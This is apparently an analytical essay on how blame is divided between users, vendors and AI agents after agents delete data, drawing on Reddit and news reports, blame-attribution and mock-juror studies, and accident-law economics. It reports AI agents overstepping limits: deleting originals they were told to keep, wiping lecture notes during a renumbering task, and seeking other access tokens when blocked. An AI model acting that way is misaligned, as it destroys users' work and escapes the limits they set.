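In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had just deleted 48,218 files from a live project. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) gives a fuller account in Ukrainian. Its title is how the agent reported the loss.

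The developer was working on software that analyses historical data on stock options. He told the agent to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven tasks went well. For the last, the agent had to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows folders that were links to the original files. While clearing out files, it treated the links as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted the originals. It deleted about 55,550 files altogether, when it should have deleted about 7,300.

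The post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days. Commenters told the developer to use Git and to send his files regularly to a remote service such as GitHub. A bot that summarises Reddit discussions wrote that the community's verdict was clear and that people were tearing into him for not following basic development practices. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) ran the subheading "A classic case of FAFO, Reddit agrees". FAFO is slang for taking a foolish risk and suffering for it.

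The criticism was partly fair. A recent copy on another machine would have saved most of the work, and the developer apparently had none. But he did use Git. The agent also deleted the versions stored in his local repository, so Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. He had also told the agent to leave the originals alone, which was the most important instruction. A better prompt would have warned the agent about the links, but he could have written that only if he had foreseen the mistake.

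The replies are not a survey of public opinion. People chose whether to comment, one person could comment many times, and a forum about Claude attracts people who already use it. Some commenters suggested ways to recover the files, which is little evidence of whom they blamed. The "verdict" was a program's summary of the discussion, and nobody had counted votes.

Journalists also explained the deletion in different ways. SC Media UK's headline, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, named the technical mistake, which involved a type of link called a junction. The French site Developpez.com, in *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, traced the loss to a faulty clean-up script that the agent had written. TechRadar called the event "a terrifying warning about AI agents" two days before it published Fadilpašić's article. These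 explanations are compatible, because the script explains the deletion and the missing copy explains why the developer could not easily undo it.

In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described a similar accident. Claude, assigned to renumber pages, deleted a year of his constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox and told the story as a warning.

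Baude had a copy, so the main criticism of the developer does not apply to him. Renumbering pages also does not normally involve deleting anything. A critic could still say that he should have kept the agent away from files he cared about, but an agent that can work only on unimportant files is not very useful.

### "AI didn't delete your database, you did"

Some programmers respond to such accidents by telling the user that "AI didn't delete your database, you did". The slogan is crude, but a serious argument supports it. An agent can delete only what somebody has let it reach, and its users should know that language models make mistakes. A user who gives an agent access to the only copy of important data has therefore taken a foreseeable and easily avoidable risk.

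There are also dangers besides agents, as Amazon argued about Kiro. If a single command can wipe out a company's records, somebody will probably issue it eventually. A separate copy of the records protects against all such accidents, including agent mistakes that nobody has thought of yet, so a company without one was already at risk before it installed the agent.

An agent also can't be held accountable the way its user can. It can't repay a customer and loses nothing by apologizing, while its user can change how they work the next day. Good engineering teams do this after their own accidents. When a programmer deletes the main copy of the code by mistake, colleagues restore it and then automate the step that went wrong. Users also benefit from letting an agent work unsupervised, so it seems unfair for them to take credit for the hours saved and blame the vendor for the loss.

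Nearly all of this is good advice to users, but it explains only why the data stayed lost, not why the agent deleted it. Baude followed the advice about copies, and the agent still deleted his notes. If users should know that agents make mistakes, the company that trained the model should know it even better. Like Amazon's argument, the phrase "sooner or later" leaves out how often each kind of mistake happens.

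### Who chose the means

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people in Britain and the United States judge an AI system and its user. Participants read a story in which a widely used AI broke into hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank and caused millions of dollars in losses. In the basic version, a user asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and it decided by itself to hack the bank.

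Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much Henry and the AI had each caused the loss and how much each deserved blame for it. They rated the two separately, so the scores need not add up to 100. In the first study, with 50 participants, the AI scored 80.4 for cause and 78.4 for blame, while Henry scored 42.2 and 45.

Later studies, with about 160 participants each, changed the story. The table gives average scores, rounded to whole numbers.

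| Version of the story | Participants | AI: cause | AI: blame | User: cause | User: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 54 | 62 | 47 | 82 | 87 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 56 | 80 | 74 | 51 | 50 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 52 | 78 | 73 | 48 | 49 |
| AI chooses hacking, developer was negligent | 78 | 73 | 68 | 38 | 36 |

People blamed the user, Henry, more when he specified the hacking and the AI more when it chose the hacking itself. Whether the AI also chose the goal made almost no difference. When the AI chose both, participants still gave Henry a blame rating of 49, although he had only told it that he wanted money for a political campaign and had not asked it to do anything.

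The fourth version added the AI's developer, a company that had not tested the AI's security properly. Henry, the user, scored 38.1 for cause, down from 50.9, while the AI's score did not change significantly. The developer scored 82 for both cause and blame. Henry's scores fell even though this version also said that he had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked and that the developer expected users to supervise it continuously, which should have made him look worse.

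The developer in the story was negligent, so the study does not show that merely mentioning a developer helps the user. Carro and Lagnado also compared two groups recruited for separate studies, and the drop in the user's score was barely statistically significant. When the user had ordered the hacking, adding a developer who had ignored a known danger did not lower the user's causation score.

Describing the AI in more detail had a larger effect. In another study, the story described an agent as a language model that plans the steps and a separate tool that carries them out. When the AI had chosen the hacking, the user's score for cause fell to 25.0, half the score when the story treated the AI as a single thing. The tool scored 78 and the language model 69. Participants seem to have spread responsibility over more parts of the product, even though they rated each party on a separate scale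 and did not have to lower the user's score to do so.

Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. People judged him much more harshly than they had judged the AI for the same act, possibly because they think a human can refuse an order and an AI can't. Average blame was 87 for the human and 47 for the AI when the hacker had followed an explicit order, and 94 and 74 when the hacker had chosen the method. If that explanation is right, calling an accident "human error" changes who is responsible and applies a stricter standard.

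### Saying that the user allowed it

When a vendor says the user allowed an action, the story sounds more like the version in which the user ordered the hacking. This probably increases blame on the user and reduces blame on the agent, though Carro and Lagnado did not test such statements. Even if the agent chose to delete the database, the choice looks like the user's once readers learn that the user approved the command.

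The effect would probably be smaller than the difference between 50 and 87 in the table. The story in which Henry ordered the hacking called him "malicious" and had him ask for a crime in plain words, whereas somebody who approves a confusing command by mistake intends no harm. A proper test would keep Henry's vague request and have him approve a line of code he could not understand when the AI asked permission to run it.

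"Allowed" can also mean that the user turned off approval requests or gave the agent a powerful token, without deciding on any particular deletion. When Amazon blamed "user error" for the Cost Explorer outage, a casual reader could easily have thought that the engineer had told Kiro to delete something.

The results for the developer and the separate parts also suggest that people may blame the user more when an account describes the user's settings in detail and the product in a word or two than when it describes both equally. A vendor could write such an account without saying anything false.

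### The mock jurors

Jurors often have to divide fault in percentages, so more for one party means less for another. They also can't assign fault to an AI system, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what happens to the blame people would have given the AI.

They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases of accidental harm. Participants first learned a simplified test of legal fault. An act counted only if it was careless, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and a reasonable observer could have foreseen that kind of harm. Each participant then judged two of four cases in three phases:

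1. They divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the vendor and the AI system.
2. They learned that an AI system could not bear legal fault, and divided the 100 percent again among the other three.
3. They learned how the law would turn their percentages into compensation, and could change them once more.

The cases involved a fake kidnapping call, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. In the last, an electronics shop owner shares a web server with a neighbour who runs a restaurant. The shop owner manages the server, leaves the files unlabelled and ignores two emails from the server company recommending its free backups. The neighbour gives the password to an AI system and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning the shop's data. The AI finds the server full, assumes that orders more than a week old no longer matter, and deletes them without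 asking. The shop owner loses $100,000.

This case resembles real accidents in that it involved a vague request, too much access, no backup and an agent that guessed. In the second phase, participants assigned the shop owner 41 percent of the fault on average. Nguyen and colleagues had written the case to suggest about 50 percent, so the average doesn't estimate how much fault people would assign to a typical victim.

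Only 69 of the 190 participants in this part of the analysis (36 percent) assigned the AI any fault in either of their cases. Participants blamed it more often when the vendor's product had contributed to the harm. In the data-loss case, 37 percent of answers gave the AI some fault, compared with about 10 percent in the weight-loss case, where a doctor had testified that the AI's diet was safe. People who thought of AI systems as having minds were hardly more likely than others to blame the AI.

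One participant assigned the AI 65 percent of the blame for the lost data because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first". The same person saw no separate fault in the vendor, which "wasn't directly involved in the deletion", although the vendor had built the AI and, according to the case, could easily have made it ask first. This juror seems to have excused the vendor because the AI carried out the deletion. Headlines about a "rogue" agent that apologises for its own carelessness, like the one about Baude's notes, may encourage the same thinking.

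In Carro and Lagnado's studies, by contrast, the AI got high average blame scores. The questions differed as well as the stories. Someone who has just learned a legal test and has only 100 points to divide may give an AI none, yet rate it 70 out of 100 when asked only how much blame it deserves.

### Where the AI's share went

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when fault that a juror first assigned to the AI moves to the user or the victim. They measure it in two ways, each based on a different idea of where the AI's share should go.

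Absolute leakage assumes that the vendor should take all of it, much as an employer answers for an employee, so any part that goes to the user or the victim counts as a leak. Proportional leakage assumes that the other three parties should keep the same shares relative to one another, so only fault beyond those proportions counts as a leak.

One juror in the manuscript case originally assigned 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 percent to the vendor, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI. After learning that the AI could not be at fault, the juror changed the split to 25 percent for the victim, 30 percent for the vendor and 45 percent for the user.

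| Division of fault | Victim | Vendor | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror's first answer | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| If the vendor took the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| If the three kept their proportions | 11.8 | 47.1 | 41.2 | – |
| Juror's second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

By the absolute measure, the victim gained 15 points and the user 10, a leak of 25. That is more than the AI's original 15 because the vendor's share also fell by 10. The proportional measure divides each of the other three shares in the juror's first answer by the 85 points that did not go to the AI. The victim's 10 points become 11.8 percent and the user's 35 become 41.2 percent. The juror's second answer gave the victim 13.2 points more than this and the user 3.8 more, a leak of about 17.

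The two measures can also disagree about whether any blame leaked. Another juror gave the same first answer and then changed it to 12, 47 and 41, which is the first answer scaled up to total 100. The user and the victim gained eight points between them, so there was absolute leakage but no proportional leakage. A third juror gave all 15 points to the vendor, so there was no leakage by either measure.

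Jurors gave the AI some fault in 97 records, where a record is one juror's answers on one case. Absolute leakage occurred in 71 of these, or 73 percent. Fault moved only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. Proportional leakage occurred in 26 of 95 records, or 27 percent. This total excludes two records in which the AI had received all the fault, because there were no other shares to scale up.

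The gap between 73 and 27 percent comes from jurors who gave the vendor roughly its proportional part of the AI's share, or more, but not all of it. Whether that is a problem depends on how much of the AI's share the vendor should bear. Someone who thinks a company should answer for everything its product does will see a leak in most records, while someone who thinks jurors should just ignore the AI and keep their other judgements will see one in about a quarter. Many of the 73 percent only rescaled their answers, so the higher figure doesn't mean that all of them turned against users. But rescaling still shifts part of the fault for the agent's conduct onto the user, which comes close to Elish's moral crumple zone.

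Jurors' views about prevention also mattered. They said whether each party had caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. In the second phase, when two parties had both caused harm by accident, the one with more of these grounds for blame got at least as much fault in 84 percent of comparisons, against 58 percent if the shares were shuffled at random. The study counted a promise or an earlier warning as a possible reason someone should have acted. Vendors' warnings and terms, which tell users to supervise agents and review their work, might therefore give a jury a reason to find the user at fault, although the experiment did not test that directly.

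Learning about compensation in the third phase seldom changed the outcome. Under some rules, a victim gets nothing once their share of the fault reaches a certain level. The victim's share crossed this threshold in 10 of 258 records where jurors had learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 where they had not. One juror in the data-loss case lowered the shop owner's share from 50 to 49 percent, just enough to save his compensation, and called this "a small adjustment". The juror otherwise gave the same reasons as before, including the two ignored emails about backups.

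### Comparisons with driving

Driving studies have produced mixed results on whether people blame the human or the machine. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Awad and colleagues in which a human and an automated system shared the driving. When both made a mistake, people blamed the automated driver less. They also cite Franklin and colleagues, who found that people blamed automated drivers more across the situations they tested. Carro and Lagnado list similarly mixed results in other fields. In a farming study, people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision, while in a healthcare study they judged humans and AI about equally.

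So people probably don't follow a general rule of blaming the machine or excusing it. Much depends on what each party could have done. When an agent proposes a deletion and the user approves it, either could have stopped it, as in shared driving, so Awad's result would suggest that the user gets more of the blame. When an agent deletes files in the middle of a long task, as Claude Code did, the user has no chance to stop it, and Carro and Lagnado's story about an AI that chose its own means is a closer match. The comparison with driving is also imperfect, since a driver can usually see the road and a user may see only a line of code.

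The two experiments on AI also used short stories that stated the facts as settled. Participants read that the AI had decided on its own to hack a bank, or that the vendor could easily have added a request for consent. In real disputes, the parties argue about these points. For example, Amazon never said whether Kiro had asked its engineer for approval. Carro and Lagnado's story was also about a deliberate crime, which may provoke more blame than a script that follows the wrong links.

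The mock jurors were also atypical, as all had a bachelor's degree and experience of online studies. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 gave up before finishing. The jurors heard no witnesses and had no discussion with other jurors, who might have pointed out that the vendor built the AI. The results are therefore a better guide to which details change people's judgements than to how much blame a real user would get.

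### When the user is also the victim

The user and the victim were different people in both experiments, but in many accidents with agents the user is also the victim. The developer who lost 48,000 files had set the task himself, and so had Baude. Crane's case was similar, though the rental firms that used his software suffered too.

When one person is both user and victim, it makes no difference to them which role the fault shifts to. Take the juror whose shares changed from 10, 40, 35 and 15 percent to 25, 30 and 45 percent. If the user and victim had been the same person, that person's share would have risen from 45 to 70 percent. The vendor's share would have been 30 percent, compared with 55 percent if it had taken on the AI's share. If the loss were $50,000 and the law reduced compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the vendor would owe $15,000 instead of $27,500, before any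 limit in its contract.

Neither experiment tested whether jurors would add the two shares together, and they might not. They might feel sorry for someone who had lost their own work. They might also decide that a person who risked only their own files had nobody else to blame, which is roughly what the developer's critics on Reddit told him.

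## How blaming users changes the incentive to fix the model

After an agent deletes a database, people can try to prevent another deletion by changing what users do or by changing the model. Users who accept the blame have a reason to pay for backups and restrict the permissions on their access tokens, while a vendor that accepts it has a reason to retrain the model. Blame can therefore lead people to spend money on the more expensive fix. Economists worked out most of this reasoning decades ago for accidents involving cars and consumer products.

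### The cheapest cost avoider

Before the 1960s, economic thinking about accidents focused mainly on compensating victims. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law also affects how careful people are. His book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) says the aim of accident law is to minimise the damage from accidents plus the cost of avoiding them. One way to do this is to put responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. In *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, Posner (2005) attacked much of the book but thought the "cheapest cost avoider" was a simplification that deserved its influence.

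Calabresi's rule places responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented the damage at the lowest cost, even if someone else behaved worse. If a user was careless with a token but the vendor could prevent such accidents for a tenth of what users would have to spend, the vendor is responsible. The rule favours the vendor if the user could have prevented the damage with a free setting.

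The economist Steven Shavell warned that looking only for the cheapest avoider can mislead. It works for accidents that either side could prevent completely, where a second precaution would waste money. More often, each side can only lower the risk, and both should take care. In an example from Shavell (2002), *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, an accident would cost 100 and has a 15 percent chance of happening if nobody takes care. Care by the injurer costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10 percent. Care by the victim costs 2 and lowers it to 12 percent, and care by both lowers it to 6 percent. The cost of care plus the average loss is 15 if nobody takes care, 14 if only the victim does, 13 if only the injurer does and 11 if both do. Anyone who looked only for the cheapest avoider would pick the injurer alone, for a total of 13 instead of 11.

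### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A vendor trains a model and sells it as an agent to 10,000 customers. Each customer has a 1 percent chance per year of losing $50,000 because the agent deletes something, so customers can expect 100 accidents a year, costing them $5 million in total. The vendor could halve the risk by spending $1 million a year on retraining the model. Customers could also halve it by spending $200 each on precautions such as keeping tokens out of the agent's reach.

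| Who acts | Cost of the fix | Cost of precautions | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | $5m | $5m |
| Customers | – | $2m | $2.5m | $4.5m |
| Vendor | $1m | – | $2.5m | $3.5m |
| Both | $1m | $2m | $1.25m | $4.25m |

Total cost is lowest when the vendor fixes the model and customers take no extra precautions. After the fix, those precautions would cost each customer $200 and save only $125 on average.

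The fix is cheaper because the vendor pays for it once, however many customers it has, while precautions cost $200 for every customer. With 5,000 customers, the two would cost the same, and with fewer, precautions would be cheaper. If the retrained agent stopped to ask so often that each customer lost $100 worth of working time a year, the total cost with the fix would rise to $4.5 million, the same as with precautions.

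The vendor has almost no reason to pay for the fix if its contracts limit what it owes each customer to $120, as several of the terms described earlier do for a $20 subscription. It would then owe at most $12,000 a year for all 100 accidents, and the fix would save it at most $6,000 of that.

Customers can still give the vendor a reason to fix the agent by paying more for a better one. Without the fix, a well-informed customer would spend $200 a year on precautions and still expect $250 in average losses, for a total of $450. With the fix, the customer would skip the precautions and expect to lose only the $250. Each customer would therefore pay up to $200 more for the better agent, or $2 million across all customers, and the vendor could make the fix at a profit without any threat of a lawsuit. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) make the same point about a chainsaw in *The Uneasy Case for Product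 Liability*. If buyers know that a $25 guard will save them $100 in accident losses, they will pay for it, and the manufacturer will include it.

### Customers who trust precautions too much

Now suppose vendors, journalists and commenters keep blaming deletions on bad prompts and loose permissions. Customers might believe that precautions cut the risk to a tenth, when they only halve it. Without the fix, they would then expect to spend $200 a year on precautions and lose $50, for a total of $250. With the fix, they would expect a total of $225. Each would pay only $25 for the fix, or $250,000 altogether, so the vendor would not make it.

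Customers would keep buying precautions, and the real total would be $4.5 million a year, $1 million more than with the fix. Nobody would have to lie for this to happen, because the precautions do work and customers could have prevented the damage in many of the accidents. But customers who hear only that their prompts and settings caused the damage have no reason to pay for a fix to the model.

In this example, precautions remove 50 percent of the risk, and the vendor loses its reason to make the fix only if customers believe they remove more than 70 percent, so a small exaggeration would not matter. Real customers may not be so mistaken, and some may underestimate precautions instead. Someone who reads about a "rogue" AI and concludes that precautions are useless may skip easy ones that would have helped.

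The problem is worse if customers cannot tell which vendors are riskier. Shavell points out that no company will then want to spend extra on safety, because buyers will not notice and will not pay more. In his model, these companies take care only if they are liable.

### When both sides should act

If precautions cost $50 instead of $200, customers should take them and the vendor should also fix the model, because the total cost is $2.75 million with both, compared with $3 million with precautions alone and $3.5 million with the fix alone. Whether both happen depends on who pays for the remaining losses.

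| Who pays for the losses | Does the vendor make the fix? | Do customers take precautions? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed customers | Yes | Yes | $2.75m |
| Customers who think precautions cut the risk tenfold | No | Yes | $3m |
| The vendor, whatever the customer did | Yes | No | $3.5m |
| The vendor, but only if the customer took precautions | Yes | Yes | $2.75m |
| The vendor, but only if it failed to make the fix | Yes | Yes | $2.75m |

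If the vendor always repaid the full $50,000, a customer who spent $50 on precautions would gain nothing. The vendor would make the fix, but customers would stop protecting themselves, and the total cost would be higher than if customers bore every loss. So the programmers who tell users to look after their own data have a point about incentives, at least when protection is cheap. Full compensation would weaken users' motive to protect themselves but not remove it, because money rarely covers the whole loss. Crane, for example, would still have wanted to avoid spending a Saturday rebuilding other people's bookings.

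The rules in the last two rows keep both motives, because each side can save money by taking care. The first, strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, makes the vendor pay unless the user was careless. The second, ordinary negligence, makes the vendor pay only if it was careless. Shavell finds the same for comparative negligence, under which two careless parties share the loss. If everyone else is careful, a careless party expects to be the only one at fault, so the exact split hardly affects behaviour. By this reasoning, the percentages that mock jurors chose would matter less to future safety than whether the vendor and the user each expected to pay for their own carelessness.

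All of this assumes that a court can tell what careful behaviour would have been. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror, which nobody can establish after a crash. A negligence rule gives drivers no reason to improve habits that a court cannot check. A court could fairly easily find out whether a harness had asked for approval, but would struggle to decide whether the vendor had trained the model on enough examples of blocked tasks. That is an argument for the rule under which the vendor pays unless the customer was careless, because the vendor would then gain from every improvement, including those a court can't check. The same difficulty affects users, because a court can't easily check how attentively somebody read an approval request, even though it can check whether a backup existed.

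### Accidents that never reach the training team

Blaming users can also affect repairs by changing what the vendor knows. Suppose the vendor's support staff must choose one cause for every accident. A customer reports that the agent found a powerful token and deleted a database. An employee files the report under "permissions" and replies with advice about tokens, and the people who train the model never see the log.

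In the worked example, 100 accidents happen each year. If support staff file 90 of them as user error, the training team sees only ten, with losses of $500,000. A $1 million fix that halves the risk would then seem to save $250,000, so the team would reject it, although it would actually save $2.5 million. The fix looks worthwhile only if the team sees at least 40 of the accidents. Even a well-meaning vendor could make this mistake, and every user-error label might be defensible, since the customers did leave the tokens there.

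Outsiders can't easily check how often this happens, because support records and training plans are private. Amazon announced no change to Kiro after the Cost Explorer outage, but it may have sent the log to Kiro's developers without saying so publicly. When several companies supply an agent, a complaint may not reach the one that trains the model. A customer who complains about Cursor writes to Anysphere, which cannot retrain Anthropic's model and may not pass the complaint on.

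There is also evidence that a vendor may still fix its model after first blaming something else. Vendors can learn about failures from their own tests and logs, without waiting for customers to complain. Anthropic first blamed its 2026 incidents mostly on the test set-up, but it later found faults in its models and added tests for them. However, Anthropic already had the complete logs and was under public scrutiny, and neither would be true if someone on a $20 plan complained.

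Lawsuits can also bring such information out. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) argue in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that it sometimes takes a lawsuit for journalists to discover the story behind a dangerous product, and that their coverage can then alert customers and regulators. Contracts that send customers to individual arbitration, as OpenAI's consumer terms do, make this less likely because arbitration is usually private.

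A vendor could reduce the problem with little effort by recording, for every accident, both what the user could have done differently and whether the agent broke an instruction or did something nobody had asked for. The support desk could still send its advice about tokens, and the training team would get these records.

### Whether liability makes products safer

In the worked example, liability can correct customers' mistaken beliefs at no cost. Real lawsuits are expensive, and legal scholars disagree about how much they improve safety.

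Polinsky and Shavell think the case for product liability is weak for many widely sold products. Companies already lose customers when their products hurt people, and regulators already require many precautions. They found little evidence that liability adds much safety beyond this. Makers of small aircraft spent about $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents fell more slowly than before. Lawsuits over a childhood vaccine rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, and the vaccine stayed essentially the same. A statistical study of American road deaths from 1950 to 1988 also found no measurable effect from liability.

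For every dollar that victims of product accidents receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs. In the worked example, customers still lose $2.5 million a year after the fix. If they recovered all of it through lawsuits at that rate, legal costs would add at least another $2.5 million, raising the total from $3.5 million to $6 million or more, which is more than doing nothing would have cost. A negligence rule could avoid most of this expense if the threat of having to pay persuaded the vendor to make the fix. A fixed payment that customers could claim without a lawyer could also avoid most of it.

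Goldberg and Zipursky reply that the lawsuits multiplied as American courts moved from ordinary negligence to a stricter rule based on product defects, so the studies measure what the stricter rule added, not how safe products would be if nobody could sue. They also consider aircraft and vaccines unusual. Much of what stops a plane from crashing also makes it fly, so its maker has to get that right anyway, and biology and regulation leave a vaccine maker few alternative designs.

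AI agents are only partly like aircraft in this respect. An agent that often deletes its users' work is a bad product, and its vendor will want to fix it regardless of the law. But the persistence that makes an agent look for another access token when its own fails also helps it finish difficult jobs. Making the agent safer may therefore make it less useful, and the vendor may not accept that unless somebody makes it worthwhile.

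Goldberg and Zipursky also argue that markets respond too late. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. John Graham, who carried out the study of road deaths, also examined five specific safety problems in vehicles. Polinsky and Shavell stress his finding that liability was not necessary for any of the improvements, because other pressures would eventually have produced them, while Goldberg and Zipursky stress that he thought liability had contributed in most cases and had sometimes sped up the improvements. Both readings are accurate, but liability can still matter a great deal when other pressures would eventually have produced the same improvement, because making it five years earlier protects people who would have been hurt in the meantime.

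Polinsky and Shavell (2010) deny in their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, that they ever proposed ending liability for all widely sold products. They object that their critics, Goldberg and Zipursky, cite no study in which product liability reduced accident rates, and that they call the case for product liability "easy" without discussing its costs. The second objection is strong, because showing that liability has benefits doesn't show that they are worth the cost. But Goldberg and Zipursky also appeal to justice. They think someone wrongly injured by a defective product should be able to hold its maker to account, and cheaper ways of improving safety would not provide that.

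There is better evidence that ordinary negligence law prevents accidents. Posner cites a small body of research suggesting that it does, including on the roads, partly by affecting what people pay for insurance. This research concerns drivers, not manufacturers, but it is some evidence that the threat of having to pay damages can change behaviour.

Polinsky and Shavell expect markets to fail under conditions that are quite common with AI agents. They write that customers punish a company less when losses are rare or hard to trace to its product, and a loss that everyone calls user error is very hard to trace to the model. Regulation is also weaker, since coding agents go through nothing like the clinical trials that a new drug needs. They also think the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers to the company, because strangers cannot take their business elsewhere. The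 car rental firms that suffered when PocketOS lost its data were strangers in this sense, since they had not chosen Cursor and could not cancel it. So even Polinsky and Shavell's sceptical reasoning gives some support to liability for agents, if the legal costs can be kept down.

Courts might treat new products more harshly than old ones. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues that a new product may be safer overall but pose unfamiliar dangers, and that a legal bias against those dangers would discourage such products. This bias could hurt an agent that prevents more accidents than it causes, because only the accidents it causes lead to lawsuits.

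### Evidence from workers' compensation

Workers' compensation is the best-known case of making one side pay regardless of fault. Injured workers once had to show that their employer had been negligent. Now they are paid without proving fault, and employers fund the payments through insurance premiums. If the theory is right, employers should have become more careful and workers less so.

Calabresi thought the effect on employers was much larger, and wrote that the change made an "enormous" difference in reducing accidents. Posner objects that Calabresi gave no data. He thinks it is unclear whether the change had any systematic effect, and that it may have increased injuries by making workers less careful. He refers to work by the economists Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor, and by Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi, but does not describe their results. His objection is a good reason not to rely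 on Calabresi's claim, but it does not show that the claim is false.

Making owners pay more for injuries may well have had different effects in different workplaces. A factory owner could put a guard on a machine and protect everyone who used it. In an old coal mine, small groups of miners worked out of the foreman's sight and decided for themselves whether to prop up the roof before digging further. Both owners would have had a reason to prevent injuries, but the mine owner could do less to prevent them.

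Accidents with agents include both kinds. Training is like the machine guard, because the vendor can change it for everybody at once. Choosing where to keep a token is more like the roof prop, because the user does it when the vendor is not there. A rule that made vendors pay for all damage would probably improve training but also make some users careless about tokens. The evidence from workers' compensation does not show which effect would be larger.

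### Reputation, competition and business customers

Vendors have other reasons to fix their models, and the most obvious is reputation. Polinsky and Shavell give examples of how severely customers can react. The painkiller Tylenol's market share fell from 35 to 5 percent in 1982, when seven people died after taking contaminated capsules. The juice company Odwalla lost 90 percent of its sales after an outbreak of *E. coli*. Volvo, by contrast, has been able to charge more for its cars because of its reputation for safety.

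Customers in these cases knew which product to avoid. After an AI agent deletes data, customers may be told that the model, the harness, the hosting company or the user was at fault. The Tylenol case also shows that a company's reputation can suffer for something it did not do, since, as Goldberg and Zipursky note, somebody had tampered with the capsules. Companies therefore have a reason to dispute blame as well as to prevent accidents, and disputing blame may be cheaper.

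Suppose that each of the 100 accidents in the worked example costs the vendor $20,000 in lost sales if the public blames the AI, and nothing if it blames the user. If the public blames the AI for all of them, the vendor loses $2 million. The fix would halve that loss but costs $1 million, so the vendor would only break even. Persuading the public that half the accidents were user error would also save $1 million and would cost only a few press statements, but customers would still lose their data. Concern for its reputation therefore gives the vendor a reason to fix the model only to the extent that the public can tell good excuses from bad ones.

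Competition also gives vendors a weak incentive to make agents safer, because customers may not notice the improvement. If the yearly risk of an accident were 1 percent, about 90 percent of customers would go ten years without one, so halving the risk would make little visible difference to them. But they would notice straight away if an agent asked more questions or gave up more often. Usability helped decide which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic released, for instance. Competition can therefore reward a vendor for making an agent less cautious until published tests or accidents reveal the danger.

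Large business customers are in a better position. A company with 1,000 employees using the agent, each with the same 1 percent risk, would see about ten accidents a year, and about five after the fix. The company could notice that drop, although a single year's count could mislead. It can also run its own tests with decoy tokens, and it spends enough to negotiate a warranty or a higher liability cap. If the vendor then fixes the model for everyone, small customers benefit without having negotiated.

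Companies that build agents on other firms' models could put even more pressure on those firms. Anysphere sees what Cursor does for many users, so it could compare how often different models delete things and steer its customers toward the safer ones. But its terms leave most of the losses with those customers, so its main reason to do this is also to protect its reputation. If it owed them even $1,000 whenever an agent broke an explicit rule and deleted something, it would have to count those deletions, and it could show the counts to the companies that train the models.

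## Past cases in which "operator error" hid a design fault

In older industries, people blamed military pilots, American drivers, radiation therapists and hospital nurses for accidents with the machines they used, until somebody compared enough accidents to see that the design was partly responsible. These cases are famous because the design turned out to be at fault, so they cannot show how often a claim of user error is wrong. They are more useful for learning what it took to correct a mistaken claim.

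### Landing gear and flaps

Flaps are hinged panels on an aircraft's wings that help it fly slowly, and pilots raise them after landing. On several American aircraft of the Second World War, the flap control was next to the landing gear control and looked much the same. Pilots who meant to raise the flaps sometimes raised the wheels instead, and the aircraft dropped onto its belly.

The air force generally blamed the pilots. Its deputy commander, Ira Eaker, told a Senate subcommittee that about 70 percent of military accidents were due to pilot error, according to the Truman Library. *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022) quotes the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones as saying that engineers customarily dealt with accidents due to faulty equipment, while the people who selected and trained pilots dealt with accidents due to pilot error. A pilot-error report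 therefore went to staff who could not change the cockpit controls, much as a user-error report may go no further than a vendor's support desk.

In 1943 the air force asked Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at Wright Field in Ohio, to find out why pilots kept raising the wheels by mistake. *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997) recounts that Chapanis immediately noticed how similar the wheel and flap controls were. He also noticed that crews of the C-47, a transport plane, never made this mistake. Its two controls were farther apart and worked differently. C-47 crews belonged to the same air force, so the cockpit was a more likely explanation than carelessness. As a quick repair, mechanics attached a small rubber-tyred wheel to the gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever. Roscoe writes that crews of the modified aircraft then stopped making the mistake.

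The story may have become exaggerated as people retold it. Roscoe wrote largely from memory and gives no accident counts. One contributor to an aviation enthusiasts' discussion, *B-17 crashes due to confusing controls*, doubts that the story applies to the P-47, a fighter Roscoe includes, because its two levers moved in different directions. Accidents caused by confusing flaps and landing gear were still among the most common when the air force published its wartime research, edited by Fitts, as *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (1947). The new knobs may have worked where mechanics fitted them, but many cockpits evidently lacked them.

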